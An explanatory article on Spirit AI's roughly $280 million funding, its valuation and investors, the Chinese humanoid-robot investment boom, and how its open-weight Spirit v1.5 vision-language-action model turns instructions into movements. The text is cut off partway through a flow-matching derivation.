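# Spirit AI's $280 million funding and the evidence for training robots on human data

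## Spirit AI and the terms needed to follow its claims

Spirit AI (千寻智能) is a Chinese company that builds humanoid robots and, above all, the AI models that control them. In February 2026, it announced that it had raised about $280 million. In a press release of 25 February, Spirit AI (2026) said the funding was meant to bring general-purpose robot-control models into wider use, and described training those models on video of people and data from wearable sensors. The company's field is embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot body.

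### The company

Han Fengtao, Gao Yang and Zheng Lingyin founded Spirit AI in January 2024, although Zhang (2024), in *Chinese Startup Spirit AI Banks Nearly USD28 Million in Angel Financing*, gives February. Han, the chief executive, was previously chief technology officer of Rokae Robotics, an industrial robot maker that he co-founded, according to The Wire China. Zheng, who runs operations, also helped found Rokae, according to 钛媒体's July 2026 company history, *打破行业融资速度记录，具身黑马踩中物理AI狂热*. Gao, the chief scientist, is also an assistant professor at Tsinghua University and has a PhD from Berkeley. His academic work includes research on scaling laws for robots that learn from demonstrations, which is close to the question the company has now staked its money on. A scaling law is a measured formula for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows.

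Spirit AI had nearly 60 employees when a reporter visited in 2025 for KrASIA's *This startup thinks large models will finally make robots useful*, a profile and interview with Han. By September 2026 it had about 300 employees and around 1,000 contractors who record their own movements at home or in factories, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), a Reuters report. Xie Junyuan, who joined from ByteDance in March 2025 to lead the firm's work on models, reportedly left in April 2026, and Guo Junliang, formerly of Microsoft Research Asia, now has that job.

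Some sources call Spirit AI a Beijing company and others a Hangzhou one. Spirit AI (2025) gave Beijing as its headquarters in an October 2025 investor briefing, and Caixin's *China’s Spirit AI Valued at Over 10 Billion Yuan After Two Funding* (2026) also describes it as Beijing-based. But eHangzhou's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026), on the Hangzhou government's website, describes the company as "founded in Hangzhou".

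Both can be right if Spirit AI moved its registration from Hangzhou to Beijing in spring 2026, as business-registry news suggests. In April, the registered firm had "Hangzhou" in its name, Han as legal representative and capital of 2.8472 million yuan, according to an item linked from 证券时报's *千寻智能完成股改*. By early July, a firm with "Beijing" in the same place in its name also had Han as legal representative, and 钛媒体's *千寻智能变更为股份公司* put its capital at about 2.847 million yuan. These are most likely the same company, though this is an inference from the matching figures. It still has a presence in Hangzhou, where the Beijing firm had set up a wholly owned robot subsidiary, as DoNews' *千寻智能在杭州成立机器人公司 注册资本1000万* (2026) reported in June.

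### Han's diagnosis

On 30 June 2023, while still at Rokae, Han published a 10,000-word essay on why robots had not become part of everyday life and why sales stayed slow after years of hype. He blamed poor usability, which he attributed to a lack of intelligence, and proposed large AI models as the remedy. He later gave KrASIA an example from his old job. Factories and laundries have to fold large quantities of clothes, but industrial robots could not do it. Cloth rarely lies the same way twice, and a stronger or more precise arm does little to solve that problem.

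Han said Spirit AI puts roughly 80% of its effort into models and 20% into hardware. The company still builds its own robots, partly because he expects the best training data to eventually come from robots that customers are using.

The diagnosis is somewhat too broad. In the same interview, Han listed dexterous hands, two-legged walking, battery life and touch sensing as problems that AI alone will not solve, so his argument fits arms on a wheeled base, which Spirit AI sells, better than walking humanoids. A shortage of intelligence also hasn't kept every robot from selling. Unitree, a Chinese rival better known for its hardware, shipped more than 5,500 robots in 2025, by 钛媒体's count. Asked about Unitree, Han said people will start asking what the robots can do once the buzz dies down.

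### Clearing a table, with and without a VLA model

Suppose a robot has to clear a table after dinner. In the conventional approach, an engineer works out in advance where everything will be and writes the job as a list of steps: move the gripper to this point, close it, lift by twenty centimetres, carry the bowl to that point, open. This works well as long as the bowl is where the engineer expected. Physical Intelligence, the American rival to which Spirit AI most often compares itself, says this need for predictability is why most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where people can fix the objects and their locations beforehand. In a home, somebody may nudge the bowl, and the gripper will miss it. The engineer can add a routine for finding bowls, then another for bowls under napkins, but there is no obvious end to the exceptions.

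A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "clear the table", and outputs robot movements. Nobody has to enter the position of a bowl on the table. The model computes the next short stretch of arm movement, the robot carries it out, and the cycle repeats with new camera images. If the bowl has moved, the new images show its new position, and the model can adjust the arm's movement, though it may fail to.

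A known weakness of this approach is that the model may link a certain view to a certain movement without representing how the movement will change the scene. 爱范儿's *机器人也开始修炼见闻色，星尘智能发布具身基础模型 Lumo-2，让动作更快更准了* (2026) describes this as a kind of reflex. Some developers therefore add a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene after a given action. Spirit AI says its latest model combines this approach with a world model.

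In July 2026 the company staged something close to the table example at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to 证券时报's *千寻智能韩峰涛：完美数据教不出能干活的人形机器人 我们坚持使用“脏数据”*. Told to tidy a living room, its robot put a cola in the fridge and moved dirty bowls from the dining table to a dishwasher. When a child threw a ball of tissue on the floor, the robot stopped, put the tissue in the bin and resumed tidying. A robot following a fixed list of steps could not easily do this. The demonstration is thin evidence, though, because the company chose the setting and the article gives no count of attempts and failures.

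### Where the movements come from

A VLA model usually learns movements through **imitation learning**, which means training a robot to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Someone clears the table many times while a computer records the camera images and the movement made at each instant. During training, the model receives the images and the instruction and predicts a movement. An algorithm compares the prediction with the recorded movement and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the next prediction is a little closer. Scenes unlike any in the recordings are a problem for this method. For example, if no demonstrator ever dropped a bowl, the model has no example of picking one up off the floor.

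The most direct way to get demonstrations is **teleoperation**, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the robot's images and movements. Han calls teleoperation data highly precise because every recorded movement is one that the same robot can make. The data is also scarce because each hour of it takes an hour of both a robot's and a person's time.

Developers therefore train in stages. **Pre-training** uses a large, broad dataset, and **fine-tuning** then uses a smaller one for a particular task or robot. In the table example, pre-training might use video of people stacking plates and wiping up spills in thousands of kitchens, and fine-tuning might use a few hours of data from one robot model loading one kind of dishwasher. Han told KrASIA in 2025 that Spirit AI pre-trained on internet video, fine-tuned on data from its own teleoperation centre and then used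 reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to raise the success rate.

He compared this to learning to swim, where videos teach the basics and then a coach takes over. He was still using the comparison in November 2026, in 金融界's *千寻智能韩峰涛谈具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻* (2026), but now emphasized that watching videos hardly teaches anyone to swim and that a learner needs correction and a lot of time in the water. The two versions are compatible, but they leave open how much video can teach a robot, an empirical question that was a large part of what the investors were paying to answer.

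Training robots on human data is hard because of the **embodiment gap**, the differences between a human body and a robot, or between two robots, that make one's movements hard to use for the other. A person may lift a bowl with the thumb over the rim and four fingers underneath. Spirit AI's newest robot has three fingers on each hand, so it needs a different grip, and ordinary video does not record how hard the person squeezed. Differences between robots cause similar problems. Han said datasets released by the Chinese robot maker Agibot were useful for pre-training but not for fine-tuning, because data from machines with other specifications, sensors and recording frequencies do not work directly on Spirit AI's hardware.

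### The data problem, and Spirit AI's answer

Developers of language models could start with the enormous amount of text already on the internet, but no comparable store of robot movements existed. A web search will find many pictures of cups, but not the finger positions for grasping one or the movements that correct a bad grasp. *SPEAR-1*, a paper by Nikolov, Albanese and colleagues on a robot-control model, describes large-scale robot data as costly and difficult to scale. One person teleoperating one robot for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, produces 2,000 hours of recordings. At that rate, collecting the 200,000 hours of interaction data that Spirit AI claimed to hold in February 2026 would take 100 people and 100 robots a year, before allowing for breakdowns or discarded takes.

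Simulation can get around this for some tasks, since a computer can generate practice runs cheaply. But Han and Gao have each said that simulators handle rigid objects well and soft ones badly. The napkins on the dinner table would therefore be harder to simulate than the plates. According to AsiaOne, Spirit AI relies overwhelmingly on real-world data.

Its answer to the shortage is a claim in two parts:

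- (a) Varied, unscripted data train a better robot model than clean, scripted data do.
- (b) Data from people, with no robot present, can train robots.

Scripted collection of the table task would have a demonstrator repeatedly lift the same bowl from the same spot with the same grip, and discard untidy attempts. Gao told Reuters that operators at other Chinese centres may repeat a movement more than 50 times to get one clean example. In unscripted collection, the demonstrator is told only the goal and may stack things in any order or go back for a forgotten fork. Spirit AI argued in a January 2026 release, *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source*, that such sessions capture how people move from one skill to the next and how they recover when something goes wrong.

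The company calls this material "dirty data", but it has used the term in different ways. In the January release, it emphasized variety and the lack of a script. When Han explained the idea to 证券时报 in July, he described failures and disturbances, such as a bottle slipping from the grip, an object hidden from view, or an interrupted task. These properties are separate, since a collection can be varied but contain few mistakes, or repeat the same mistake on a single task. An experiment showing that variety helps would therefore not establish that mistakes help. Mistakes also carry an obvious risk in imitation learning, because the model copies what it is given.

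The attraction of (b) is its lower cost, since people are more plentiful than robots. Spirit AI says its wearable devices save 90% compared with teleoperation. The obstacle is the embodiment gap.

The company presents (a) and (b) as one strategy, but either could be true without the other. A teleoperator can use a robot to clear a table without following a script. People wearing sensors can also collect data by following a script. In September 2026, Reuters found dozens of young people at the Beijing data centre wearing sensors and repeating motions such as opening fridges and cutting vegetables. This produces data without robots, but it sounds much more like a drill than ordinary housework.

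### Products

Spirit AI released a video of a coffee-making robot in July 2024. In March 2025, it released an early version of its first VLA model, Spirit v1, with a single-take demonstration of clothes-folding. Its main products since then have been two robots and two models.

- **June 2025: Moz1.** A humanoid robot on wheels, for industrial and other complex handling work. The name comes from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mozi.
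- **January 2026: Spirit v1.5.** A VLA model, with weights and code open to outside researchers, which at its release stood first on the RoboChallenge benchmark.
- **June 2026: Spirit v1.6.** The model behind the living-room demonstration. Spirit AI announced it with a first place on another benchmark, RoboArena, whose organisers removed the entry that same month.
- **July 2026: Moz2.** A robot for shops, hotels and office buildings, with 32 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement). According to Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026), the company designed it together with its data-collection devices, so that recordings of people would carry over to the robot more directly.

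高 (2026) reported in *千寻智能亮相 2026 WRC，长程任务能力30天提升超15%* that the company was still exhibiting Spirit v1.6 and Moz2 at the World Robot Conference in August. Han did not name a successor to either in his November interview with 金融界.

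## The financing: amounts, investors and valuation

Spirit AI raised the $280 million (nearly 2 billion yuan) in two funding rounds in quick succession. It announced them in China on 24 February 2026 and published its English press release a day later. Caixin's *China’s Spirit AI Valued at Over 10 Billion Yuan* (2026) gave a valuation of more than 10 billion yuan. In the English release, Spirit AI gave no valuation and named no investors.

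Reports of the deal give three dollar figures, mostly because they converted the yuan differently. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Spirit AI bags unicorn tag with $290.5m round* converts a full 2 billion yuan at about 6.88 yuan to the dollar, and Caixin rounded the result to $290 million. But the company raised slightly less than 2 billion yuan. Its own figure of $280 million is about 1.93 billion yuan at the same rate, so it is probably the closest of the three, though this is an inference because the coverage gives no exact sum in yuan. Any English page that puts the deal at $2 billion has labeled the yuan figure as dollars, which overstates the amount about sevenfold.

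### Who bought in

*Spirit AI Secures Nearly CNY 2 Billion in Funding*, an article by Zhang and Xing for the business site EqualOcean, has the fullest list of investors, though it reads much like a press release. The best-known investors are the venture funds Yunfeng Capital (Jack Ma's fund), HongShan (formerly Sequoia Capital China) and Chaos Investment. Venture funds make money by selling their shares later at a higher price, often after a stock-market listing, so they care about what the next buyer will pay as well as whether the robots work.

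Local governments took part through the Chongqing Industrial Investment Fund-of-Funds and Hangzhou Finance and Investment Group. They generally use such funds to attract factories, jobs and tax revenue as well as to earn a financial return. If that was Hangzhou's aim, the result so far is mixed. Spirit AI's registered company appears to have moved to Beijing within months of the deal, though it has a robot subsidiary in Hangzhou.

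The industrial investors included TCL, a maker of televisions and home appliances, which invested through its venture arm. A manufacturer may want robots for its own plants, or an early look at a technology that could change its business. In Huxiu's *3个月狂揽近50亿元，马云、雷军都投了* (2026), a report republished from National Business Daily, Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, made a similar point about two of Spirit AI's financial backers, Yunfeng and Shunwei Capital, the fund of Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun. He said such investors need robots to enter their own warehouses, factories or shops, and are no longer betting on demonstrations.

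At least nine existing shareholders also bought more shares in February, including Shunwei and Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco. This is a mildly good sign, because existing shareholders usually know more about a company than newcomers. But they also have a reason to welcome a high price, which raises the paper value of the shares they already hold.

Zhang and Xing also listed the battery maker CATL, the retailer JD.com, Huawei and Xiaomi among the industrial shareholders. Some of these links may be indirect. RFID世界网's *3个月完成45亿融资！千寻智能具身基座模型超越英伟达* (2026), a repost of a Chinese article, traced one early investor, Borui Capital, to CATL's co-founder and vice-chairman Li Ping. Xiaomi's link may also be through Lei's fund. JD.com invested directly, leading a round in 2025. CATL and JD.com both use Spirit AI's robots, but their financial interest in the company gives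 them an extra reason to try its products, so their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from customers with no stake would be.

### How much of the company 2 billion yuan could buy

The investors put in slightly less than 2 billion yuan at a valuation somewhat above 10 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, they bought slightly less than a fifth of the company. If it was the value before the investment, the company was worth about 12 billion afterwards and their stake was slightly less than a sixth.

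The 20% ceiling assumes that both rounds had the same price. A company's valuation normally refers to its latest round, and the earlier one may have been priced lower. Suppose investors put in 1 billion yuan at a valuation of 5 billion, then another 1 billion at a valuation of 10 billion, with both valuations including the new money. The first group would buy 20%, which the second round would dilute to 18%. The second group would buy 10%, bringing the combined stake to 28%. The coverage gives neither the split between the rounds nor their separate prices, so the combined stake could be above 20%.

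Spirit AI's 10 billion yuan valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone has paid for the company. New investors in a start-up often receive rights that the founders' shares lack, such as first claim on the proceeds of a sale. If Spirit AI's investors received such rights, the valuation overstates what the whole company would sell for.

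### The other rounds

Spirit AI raised about a third of its total funding in February. RFID世界网 listed each round, and 钛媒体 added a total for 2024. The April details come from Caixin's *Chinese Robotics Startup Spirit AI Raises $145 Million* (2026).

| Date | Round | Amount in yuan | Leading investors | Reported valuation in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Seed, angel and angel+ | Nearly 200 million for seed and angel | Backers included Shunwei, Fortune Capital and Borui | Not given |
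| March 2025 | Pre-A | 528 million | Prosperity7 | Not given |
| July 2025 | Pre-A+ | Nearly 600 million | JD.com | Not given |
| February 2026 | Two rounds | Nearly 2 billion | Newcomers included Yunfeng, HongShan and Chaos | Above 10 billion |
| April 2026 | Not named | 1 billion | Shunwei and Yunfeng | Above 10 billion, or 20 billion |
| June 2026 | A+ | 1.5 billion | Not named | Close to 20 billion |

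The 2026 rounds add up to a little under 4.5 billion yuan, which matches the figure in TMTPost (钛媒体). National Business Daily reported "nearly 5 billion", but the rounds it listed add up to the same total, so it appears to have rounded up. The two outlets also disagree on whether there were three rounds or four, because one counts the February funding as a single round and the other counts it as two.

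Adding the earlier rounds gives about 5.8 billion yuan since the company's founding, not counting any angel+ money. That is consistent with the "about 6 billion" reported by 钛媒体. In September, however, a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne gave a total of "over US$670 million" since 2024. At the exchange rate of the time, roughly 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is 4.5 billion yuan, almost exactly the sum for 2026 alone. Someone most likely mistook the 2026 total for the total since founding. The full amount would be closer to $870 million.

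The date when the valuation reached 20 billion yuan is less certain. RFID世界网 reported that figure for the 1-billion-yuan round, which it dated to March. On 8 April, Caixin's report on the same round gave only "more than 10 billion". On 3 July, 钛媒体 cited unnamed sources for a valuation close to 20 billion. Later that month, Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) mentioned Spirit AI but did not include it among four newer robotics companies that had passed 20 billion. By September, Reuters reported Spirit AI's valuation as 20 billion.

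The company most likely reached a valuation of 20 billion yuan in the June round. If it had already reached 20 billion in the spring, raising another 1.5 billion in June at the same share price would have brought its valuation to 21.5 billion, and it should then have been on Yicai's list. A valuation of about 20 billion, or just under, after the June round would fit everything except the RFID世界网 account. In that case, the June investors paid 1.5 billion yuan for about 7.5% of the company.

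### What the money is for

In February, Spirit AI said it would spend more on its models and on systems for collecting real-world data. In June it said it would use the new money to develop the next generation of models, build data infrastructure around the world, and put robots to work in more industries. Han gave a different breakdown to National Business Daily on 3 June, saying the money would go in roughly equal parts to model training, data, and hiring and developing staff. That would be about 500 million yuan each.

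Han's version does not mention commercial rollout. Some of the staff may work on it, but the omission fits his other statements. According to 钛媒体, he has said that the question of which robot companies survive commercially will not be settled in 2026. He expects robots to sell in large numbers only once a model succeeds at 70–80% of tasks without extra training for them, and he expects large-scale deployment between the second half of 2027 and 2028. He told National Business Daily that his nearer target is a model that needs only an hour of fine-tuning data to reach a 95% success rate.

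Han justifies raising so much money now, with sales that far off, by comparing robotics in 2026 to language models in 2023. He argues that a company that cannot raise a lot of money and get its model among the leaders will no longer be a serious competitor. He also wants Spirit AI to be selling at least 100,000 robots a year before the large technology companies enter the field on a large scale. His argument makes sense if bigger training runs and datasets reliably produce better robots; otherwise, a company can spend several billion yuan and still have no lead.

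A public listing would be another source of cash. Gao declined to discuss any plans for one when Reuters asked in September. By then Spirit AI had already converted into a joint-stock company, as Chinese law requires before a company can list on a mainland exchange. Companies also convert for other reasons, so this step doesn't prove that Spirit AI plans to list.

### Revenue, and a reported departure

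Neither Spirit AI's funding announcements nor the press coverage of them gives a revenue figure, but the available evidence suggests that revenue is small. In June, National Business Daily described the company's work with CATL, Bosch and others as mainly pilot projects, with no large, regular orders yet. In September, Reuters put the number of Spirit AI robots at CATL and JD.com in the tens.

Unitree, the hardware rival that Han has dismissed, gives an idea of the revenue that usually accompanies such a valuation. It had revenue of 1.699 billion yuan in 2025 and a profit of 590 million excluding one-off items, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). In August 2026, before Unitree's shares began trading, Chinese investment banks expected a market value above 40 billion yuan, about 24 times its 2025 sales. At the same multiple, Spirit AI would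 need about 850 million yuan of annual sales to justify a valuation of 20 billion, more than tens of robots could bring in at any ordinary price.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Spirit AI, since investors usually accept a higher multiple for a younger company that might grow faster. But it shows that Spirit AI's investors are paying almost entirely for expected future sales, which depend on the models and therefore on the people who build them.

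In July, 钛媒体 reported the loss of core technical staff as a problem for the company, but the article named only one person, Xie Junyuan, who had led the work on models. It presented his April departure as hearsay and supported it with a business-registry record showing that he had stopped being a shareholder of a Spirit AI subsidiary, 万境千寻. The record is consistent with a departure but doesn't prove one, because he could have given up those shares and kept working for the parent. One reported exit doesn't show a wider loss of staff, and Guo Junliang is already in the job, but changing the head of research during a fundraising run is a real risk.

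### The price against the market

Spirit AI raised its money during a boom in Chinese embodied AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, counted 73.5 billion yuan of investment in the field in 2025, across more than 740 deals. The average deal was about 100 million yuan, and Spirit AI's two rounds in February 2026 averaged nearly ten times that. DealStreetAsia found at least six other Chinese start-ups in the field that each raised more than $100 million that month, including LimX Dynamics, X-Humanoid, Galaxea AI, Linkerbot and AI² Robotics. Spirit AI's total was larger than any of theirs, but it came from two rounds.

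For the first half of 2026, Yicai reported 93.5 billion yuan of funding across 322 deals, using figures from the investment database ITJuzi. 钛媒体 reported a little over 46 billion yuan across 288 deals. Yicai's total is about twice as large for a similar number of deals, and neither article explains its method well enough to settle which is right. Spirit AI raised about 5% of the half-year's funding on Yicai's figures and about 10% on 钛媒体's. Both sets of figures show companies raising money faster than in 2025, and 钛媒体 found that five companies received 37% of the total.

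Several Chinese rivals had similar or higher valuations. The figures for AI² Robotics come from Gasgoo's *Seeds* (2026), and those for AgiBot from TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026).

| Company | Recent financing | Valuation in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Several billion yuan, reported December 2026 | Above 60 billion |
| Unitree | Listing to raise about 4.2 billion yuan, August 2026 | Above 40 billion (banks' estimate) |
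| AI² Robotics | Nearly 5 billion yuan, June 2026 | Above 20 billion |
| X Square Robot | New round, June 2026 | Above 20 billion |
| Galaxea AI | 1 billion yuan, February 2026 | Above 20 billion by July |
| Spirit AI | 1.5 billion yuan, June 2026 | 20 billion by September |

Private valuations are approximate even when they look exact. *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding* (Dotson, 2026) listed both companies at $2.8 billion, or about 19 billion yuan, while Yicai put each above 20 billion yuan.

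AI² Robotics is the most useful comparison because it too develops its own general-purpose model and builds robots around it. In February 2026 it raised more than 1 billion yuan at a valuation above 10 billion, according to Caixin's *China’s AI² Robotics Raises Fresh Funds at Over 10 Billion Yuan Valuation* (2026), and by the end of June its valuation had passed 20 billion. Spirit AI's valuation also roughly doubled, from 10 to 20 billion yuan, probably over the same months. The most likely common cause is investor demand for the whole sector, so Spirit AI's higher valuation is poor evidence that its own models, or its "dirty data", had improved.

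### Is it a bubble?

The Chinese government raised the possibility of a bubble three months before the February deal. On 27 November 2025, Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic-planning agency, told reporters that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar. She said the country had to stop these products from flooding the market and squeezing out real research, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025). AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025) reported that Li called for a balance between "speed" and "bubble", and cited a recent Goldman Sachs warning that manufacturers were expanding production without actual orders.

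Investors do not seem to have slowed down. Yicai counted 22 Chinese embodied AI companies valued at more than 10 billion yuan by July 2026, including 19 that had passed that mark that year, Spirit AI among them. Ten robotics-related companies listed in Hong Kong in the first half of the year, and another 16 had filed to do so. Unitree, Deep Robotics, Dobot and Leju had begun the process of listing on the mainland. The state also kept investing, with a national AI investment fund backing Galbot and Deep Robotics. The government evidently wanted to curb copycat robots without reducing investment in the field.

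Li's complaint about lookalike machines only partly fits Spirit AI, which spends most of its effort on models. But investors have moved toward models too. Yicai found that 2026 investment was concentrated in robot models, large-scale data collection and the ability to deliver products, and the first two are Spirit AI's whole pitch. Models can become as crowded a field as robot bodies, particularly if several companies train similar networks on similar data.

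The main argument that the sector is in a bubble is that valuations are high relative to sales. National Business Daily reported that most companies in the sector were unprofitable and depended heavily on pilot projects and investors' money. Liu Yinghang, a partner at the advisory firm Scale Partners, told Yicai that robots confined to demonstrations, marketing and research would have only short-term commercial value, and that the bubble would grow as valuations rose. The rush to list can also be a warning sign. In February, Caixin described the sector's most valuable start-ups as racing to list before a predicted consolidation. Companies that expect a shake-out have good reason to raise cash before it happens, but listing early can also help their first investors sell shares to the public in time.

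Spirit AI's backers reply that the company can collect better data at lower cost, and can therefore build robots that do useful work. Geng Yixuan, a partner at Shunwei, praised its low-cost data collection and said it was the first to complete the loop in which robots at work supply data that improves the model. Dong Huaijin of Yunfeng said that the lasting advantage in this business comes from technology that raises productivity, and noted that Spirit AI refines its models in real industrial settings. Both men's funds own shares in the company, and neither man gave a measurement. Geng's claim that Spirit AI was first is also hard to reconcile with how few robots it had at work.

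Falling hardware costs are stronger evidence for the optimists. Tian told National Business Daily that between 2023 and 2026, the Chinese price of a harmonic reducer, a gear commonly used in robot joints, fell from 3,000–5,000 yuan to 1,500–2,000. Force sensors fell from more than 5,000 yuan to a similar price. He estimates that cheaper parts have cut the cost of a humanoid robot by 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, enough to start to make robots economical for some repetitive factory jobs. Unitree's profits also show that there is a market for robots. But cheaper parts help every manufacturer, and Unitree's machine sales are weak evidence of demand for a general-purpose robot brain.

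The February price could also be reasonable even if Spirit AI is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an investor thinks the company has a one-in-six chance of becoming worth 60 billion yuan, AgiBot's reported valuation in December, and will otherwise be worth nothing. The expected value is 10 billion yuan, the same as the February price. (A real investor would want better odds, to allow for the years of waiting and for dilution in later rounds.) By this reasoning, most of the companies in the table above could fail without any of their investors having been foolish. The argument's weak point is the 60 billion yuan figure, which is a price from the same market. If AgiBot is overvalued, this estimate of Spirit AI's potential value is too high as well.

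Investors can overpay for technology that works, especially when 22 highly valued companies are competing to sell it, so a bubble would not mean that the technology fails.

Investors in a round like February's can usually ask for accounts, contracts and test results that the public doesn't see, so their decision to buy is fair evidence that informed people thought the shares were worth the price. It is much weaker evidence that human data can train a capable robot. A buyer may pay for a one-in-six chance, for early access to robots, for a factory in Chongqing, or in the hope of selling to someone else at 20 billion, and the reason can't be inferred from the price. Investors also rely on the information available when they buy. Those in the June round bought before RoboArena's organisers removed Spirit v1.6 from first place.

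## What the released code shows about how the model works

On 12 January 2026 Spirit AI released the weights of its Spirit v1.5 model (the numbers that training adjusts) and code for running it. Anyone can download these, though outsiders cannot see what the company showed its investors. The release makes it fairly clear how the model turns an instruction into a movement, but it gives much less information about the training data, which is the part of the company's strategy that most needs checking.

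Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5 (Base)* (2026), the page that accompanies the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, names two main parts of the model. One is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 4 billion weights. Alibaba trained it on images and text, so it could recognise a cardboard box before Spirit AI gave it any robot data. The other is a diffusion transformer, which produces the movements by starting from random numbers and refining them in stages. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models.

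### One instruction, step by step

Spirit AI released weights fine-tuned for a single task, moving objects into a box, which belongs to the RoboChallenge benchmark. The model runs on the developer's own computer and exchanges images and commands with the benchmark's system over the internet. Judging by the files listed in Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5* (2026), the introductory page of the code repository, one cycle goes roughly as follows:

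1. The program looks up the written instruction and the type of robot, and receives the current camera images.
2. Qwen3-VL divides the images into small patches and the instruction into pieces of words, and converts each piece into a list of numbers. Its layers then combine these lists, so that the numbers for a patch showing a toy block can also reflect the instruction to move it.
3. The diffusion transformer starts with random numbers in place of movements. Guided by Qwen3-VL's output, it refines them over several passes.
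4. The program converts the result into the robot's own units and sends it off. The robot carries out up to 60 steps, the repository's default.
5. New images arrive and the cycle begins again.

The sequence in step 4 is an **action chunk**, a short run of future movements that the model predicts in one go. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

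$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

where $a_t$ is the movement command for time step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, each $a_t$ contains seven numbers, so a chunk of 60 steps contains 420. The repository's introduction gives no control rate, so there is no way to tell from it how many seconds 60 steps take.

Chunks help because errors in imitation learning compound. A slightly wrong movement leaves the arm somewhere the demonstrators never had it, which makes the next prediction a little worse. A 600-step job needs 600 predictions if the model predicts one step at a time, but only ten with chunks of 60. However, the robot works from old images until the chunk ends. If a block rolls away at step 5, the hand may spend the next 55 steps reaching for an empty spot. A developer can set a smaller number of steps between predictions so that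 the robot uses new images more often, but this takes more computing.

The model probably has no memory of earlier images either. Spirit AI describes its input as "current observations" and text, and Kadam and Parsa found that most VLA models use only information from the current moment. The lack of memory hardly matters for the box task, because any object still on the table needs moving, but it would matter for adding three spoonfuls of sugar to coffee, which looks much the same after two spoonfuls as after three.

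### From random noise to a movement

There are two closely related ways to train a network to turn noise into movements, flow matching and diffusion. Flow matching is the simpler one to write down. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, a paper on Physical Intelligence's model of that name, start by mixing a recorded chunk with random noise:

$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

Here $a$ is the recorded chunk of movement and $\omega$ is noise of the same size, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $\tau$ sets the proportions of the mixture, from pure noise at $\tau = 0$ to the recorded chunk at $\tau = 1$.

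The network receives the mixture and has to predict $\omega - a$, the difference between the noise and the movement. In slightly simplified notation, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (\omega - a) - f_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, c) \big\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, and $c$ everything that should guide the movement, such as the images, the joint positions and the instruction. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many recordings, noise draws and values of $\tau$.

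To produce a new movement, the program draws fresh noise $x_0$ and repeats

$$x_{\tau+\delta} = x_\tau - \delta\, f_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, c)$$

until $\tau$ reaches 1. The step size $\delta$ is 0.1 in π0.5, which makes ten passes. The minus sign is there because the network predicts the direction from the movement to the noise, and the program has to go the other way.

Suppose a movement is a single number, the recorded value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At $\tau = 0.25$ the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The network should predict −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If it predicts −1.0 instead, it is off by 0.2 and the loss is 0.04. Once it predicts −1.2 on every pass, each pass subtracts 0.1 × (−1.2), which adds 0.12. Ten passes take the number from −0.4 to 0.8.

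In the standard form of diffusion, the mixture is

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level $k$ rises. The network usually predicts $\varepsilon$ itself, with the squared error as its loss. With $\bar\alpha_k = 0.64$ and the same two values, the mixture is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0.4. A correct guess of −0.4 for the noise lets the program recover the movement, since (0.4 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.8. Early guesses in a real run are poor, so the program removes only part of the noise at each pass.

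Spirit v1.5 could use either diffusion or flow matching. The term "diffusion transformer" doesn't settle which, because it names a type of network that developers have also trained with flow matching. The code requires the diffusers software library, which has tools for both. Spirit AI also acknowledges borrowing code from openpi, the open repository of Physical Intelligence, whose π0 and π0.5 models use flow matching. That makes flow matching somewhat more likely, though this is an inference from the documentation, not from the model file, which would show the training target.

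### Two ways round an obstacle

A simpler alternative is **regression**, in which the network outputs one movement directly and training brings that movement closer to the recorded one. Regression works poorly when people do the same thing in different ways.

Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and the box. Half the demonstrators go round it on the left, which we can call −1, and half on the right, +1. A network trained with squared error must choose one number $c$ for this scene, and its average loss is

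$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)^2 = c^2 + 1$$

This is smallest at $c = 0$, straight into the vase. No demonstrator did that, but it is the average of what they did.

Flow matching avoids the problem because the random start can decide between the routes. In this example the best possible prediction has an exact formula:

$$f(x,\tau) = \frac{x - m}{1-\tau}, \qquad m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x\tau}{(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

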